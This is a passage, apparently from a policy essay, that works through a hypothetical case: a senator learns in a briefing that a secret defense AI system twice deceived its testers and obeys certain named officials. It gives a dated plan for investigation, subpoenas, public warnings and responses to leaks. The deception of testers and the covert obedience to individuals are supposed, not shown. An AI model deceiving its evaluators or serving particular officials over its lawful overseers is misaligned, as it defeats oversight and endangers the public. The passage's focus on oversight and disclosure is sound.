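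Unless Australian officials had noticed the access themselves, they could not look for further visits or decide whether to warn patients during those weeks. OpenAI may have had a fair reason to find out what had happened before raising an alarm, but it could have told the government privately that something was wrong while it kept investigating, with little risk to anyone. Likewise, the senator can report the gap in the site's security without waiting for the records on the deceptions.

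The case also affects when a deadline should start. If it starts on the day the managers learn of a deception, they have a reason not to look for one. The senator should count from the briefing, since nobody can dispute that date.

### Dates for the worked case

Suppose the briefing takes place on Monday, December 7, 2026, and the managers say that the system will finish its next version in about six months. The senator is the committee's ranking minority member, and the president belongs to the other party. When the new Congress begins in January and control of the Senate changes, the senator will probably become the committee's chair. Waiting a few weeks would then give the senator the power to schedule hearings and, with the committee's support, issue subpoenas.

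| Date | Step | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| December 7 | Report the security gap to someone who can close it; ask when the next version is due | Tell the inspector general the same day |
| December 8–11 | Speak to the chair and the other defense committee leaders; ask the Secretary for the test records and a pause; help the briefer reach the inspector general; seal a dated account | Continue with whichever leaders will listen |
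| December 21 | Test records due | Prepare a request to the new committee |
| January 11 | Closed meeting of the full committee; vote on subpoenas and on access for outside experts | Ask Senate leaders for a closed session at once |
| January 25 | Cleared experts report on the two deceptions | Use the records alone, and admit what is uncertain |
| February 1 | Closed session of the Senate | Prepare the risk-only text for release |
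| February 16 | Publish the risk-only text, unless the program has paused and the inspector general has confirmed it | Publish |
| August 16 | The committee reviews what is still secret, and again every six months | Keep the training method secret |

The public would hear the warning 71 days after the briefing, with almost four months left before the next version. If the managers had said three months instead of six, the senator should halve the intervals, which would bring the warning forward to about January 11. That would leave little time to use the new chair's powers, and the senator might have to approach the committee and the whole Senate in the same week. If the experts find that the deceptions came from a badly designed test, the senator should cancel the warning about them, because nobody could take it back later.

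The schedule doesn't include the thin warning signed by members of both parties. If the senators issued it after the closed session, its request for declassification within 30 days would delay the fuller text until March. January would be a better time to issue it, if the chair can't assemble the committee and a colleague is ready to sign.

The senator should disclose the system's obedience to named officials on a separate schedule, because those officials might be reading the senator's requests. In December the senator should ask only about testing. The members from both parties who see proof that the system obeys these officials should get about five days to end the officials' control. If they can't, the senator should publish a warning about that control without waiting for February 16. The names can become public after the officials have lost control of the system and investigators have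 secured the evidence.

### If the story leaks first

A leak would overturn these dates, and the right response depends on what has come out and what the senator can prove by then.

Until the test records arrive, the senator's only evidence is one person's remark. If a newspaper reveals the program before then, the senator should say that the inspector general ought to examine the program's safety testing, and should make no claim about deception. The briefer would be in immediate danger of retaliation, so the senator should call the inspector general before speaking to any reporter.

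If news of the program leaks after the records have confirmed the deceptions, most of the reason to wait is gone. The senator should publish the risk-only text the same day, because that text does harm mainly by confirming to rivals that the program exists, and the leak would already have done some of that. If cleared reviewers have already checked the sealed account of the deceptions for details that could help a rival, the senator could also open it to show that the concern came before the headlines.

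If the leak includes the training method, the senator should refuse to discuss it, even to correct a mistake. A rival reading an anonymous account can't be sure the method works, but it could learn from a senator's correction which parts to try. If the leak names the officials the system obeys, secrecy no longer protects the investigation. The senator should then tell the members of both parties within the hour and ask them to have the officials' access cut off that day.
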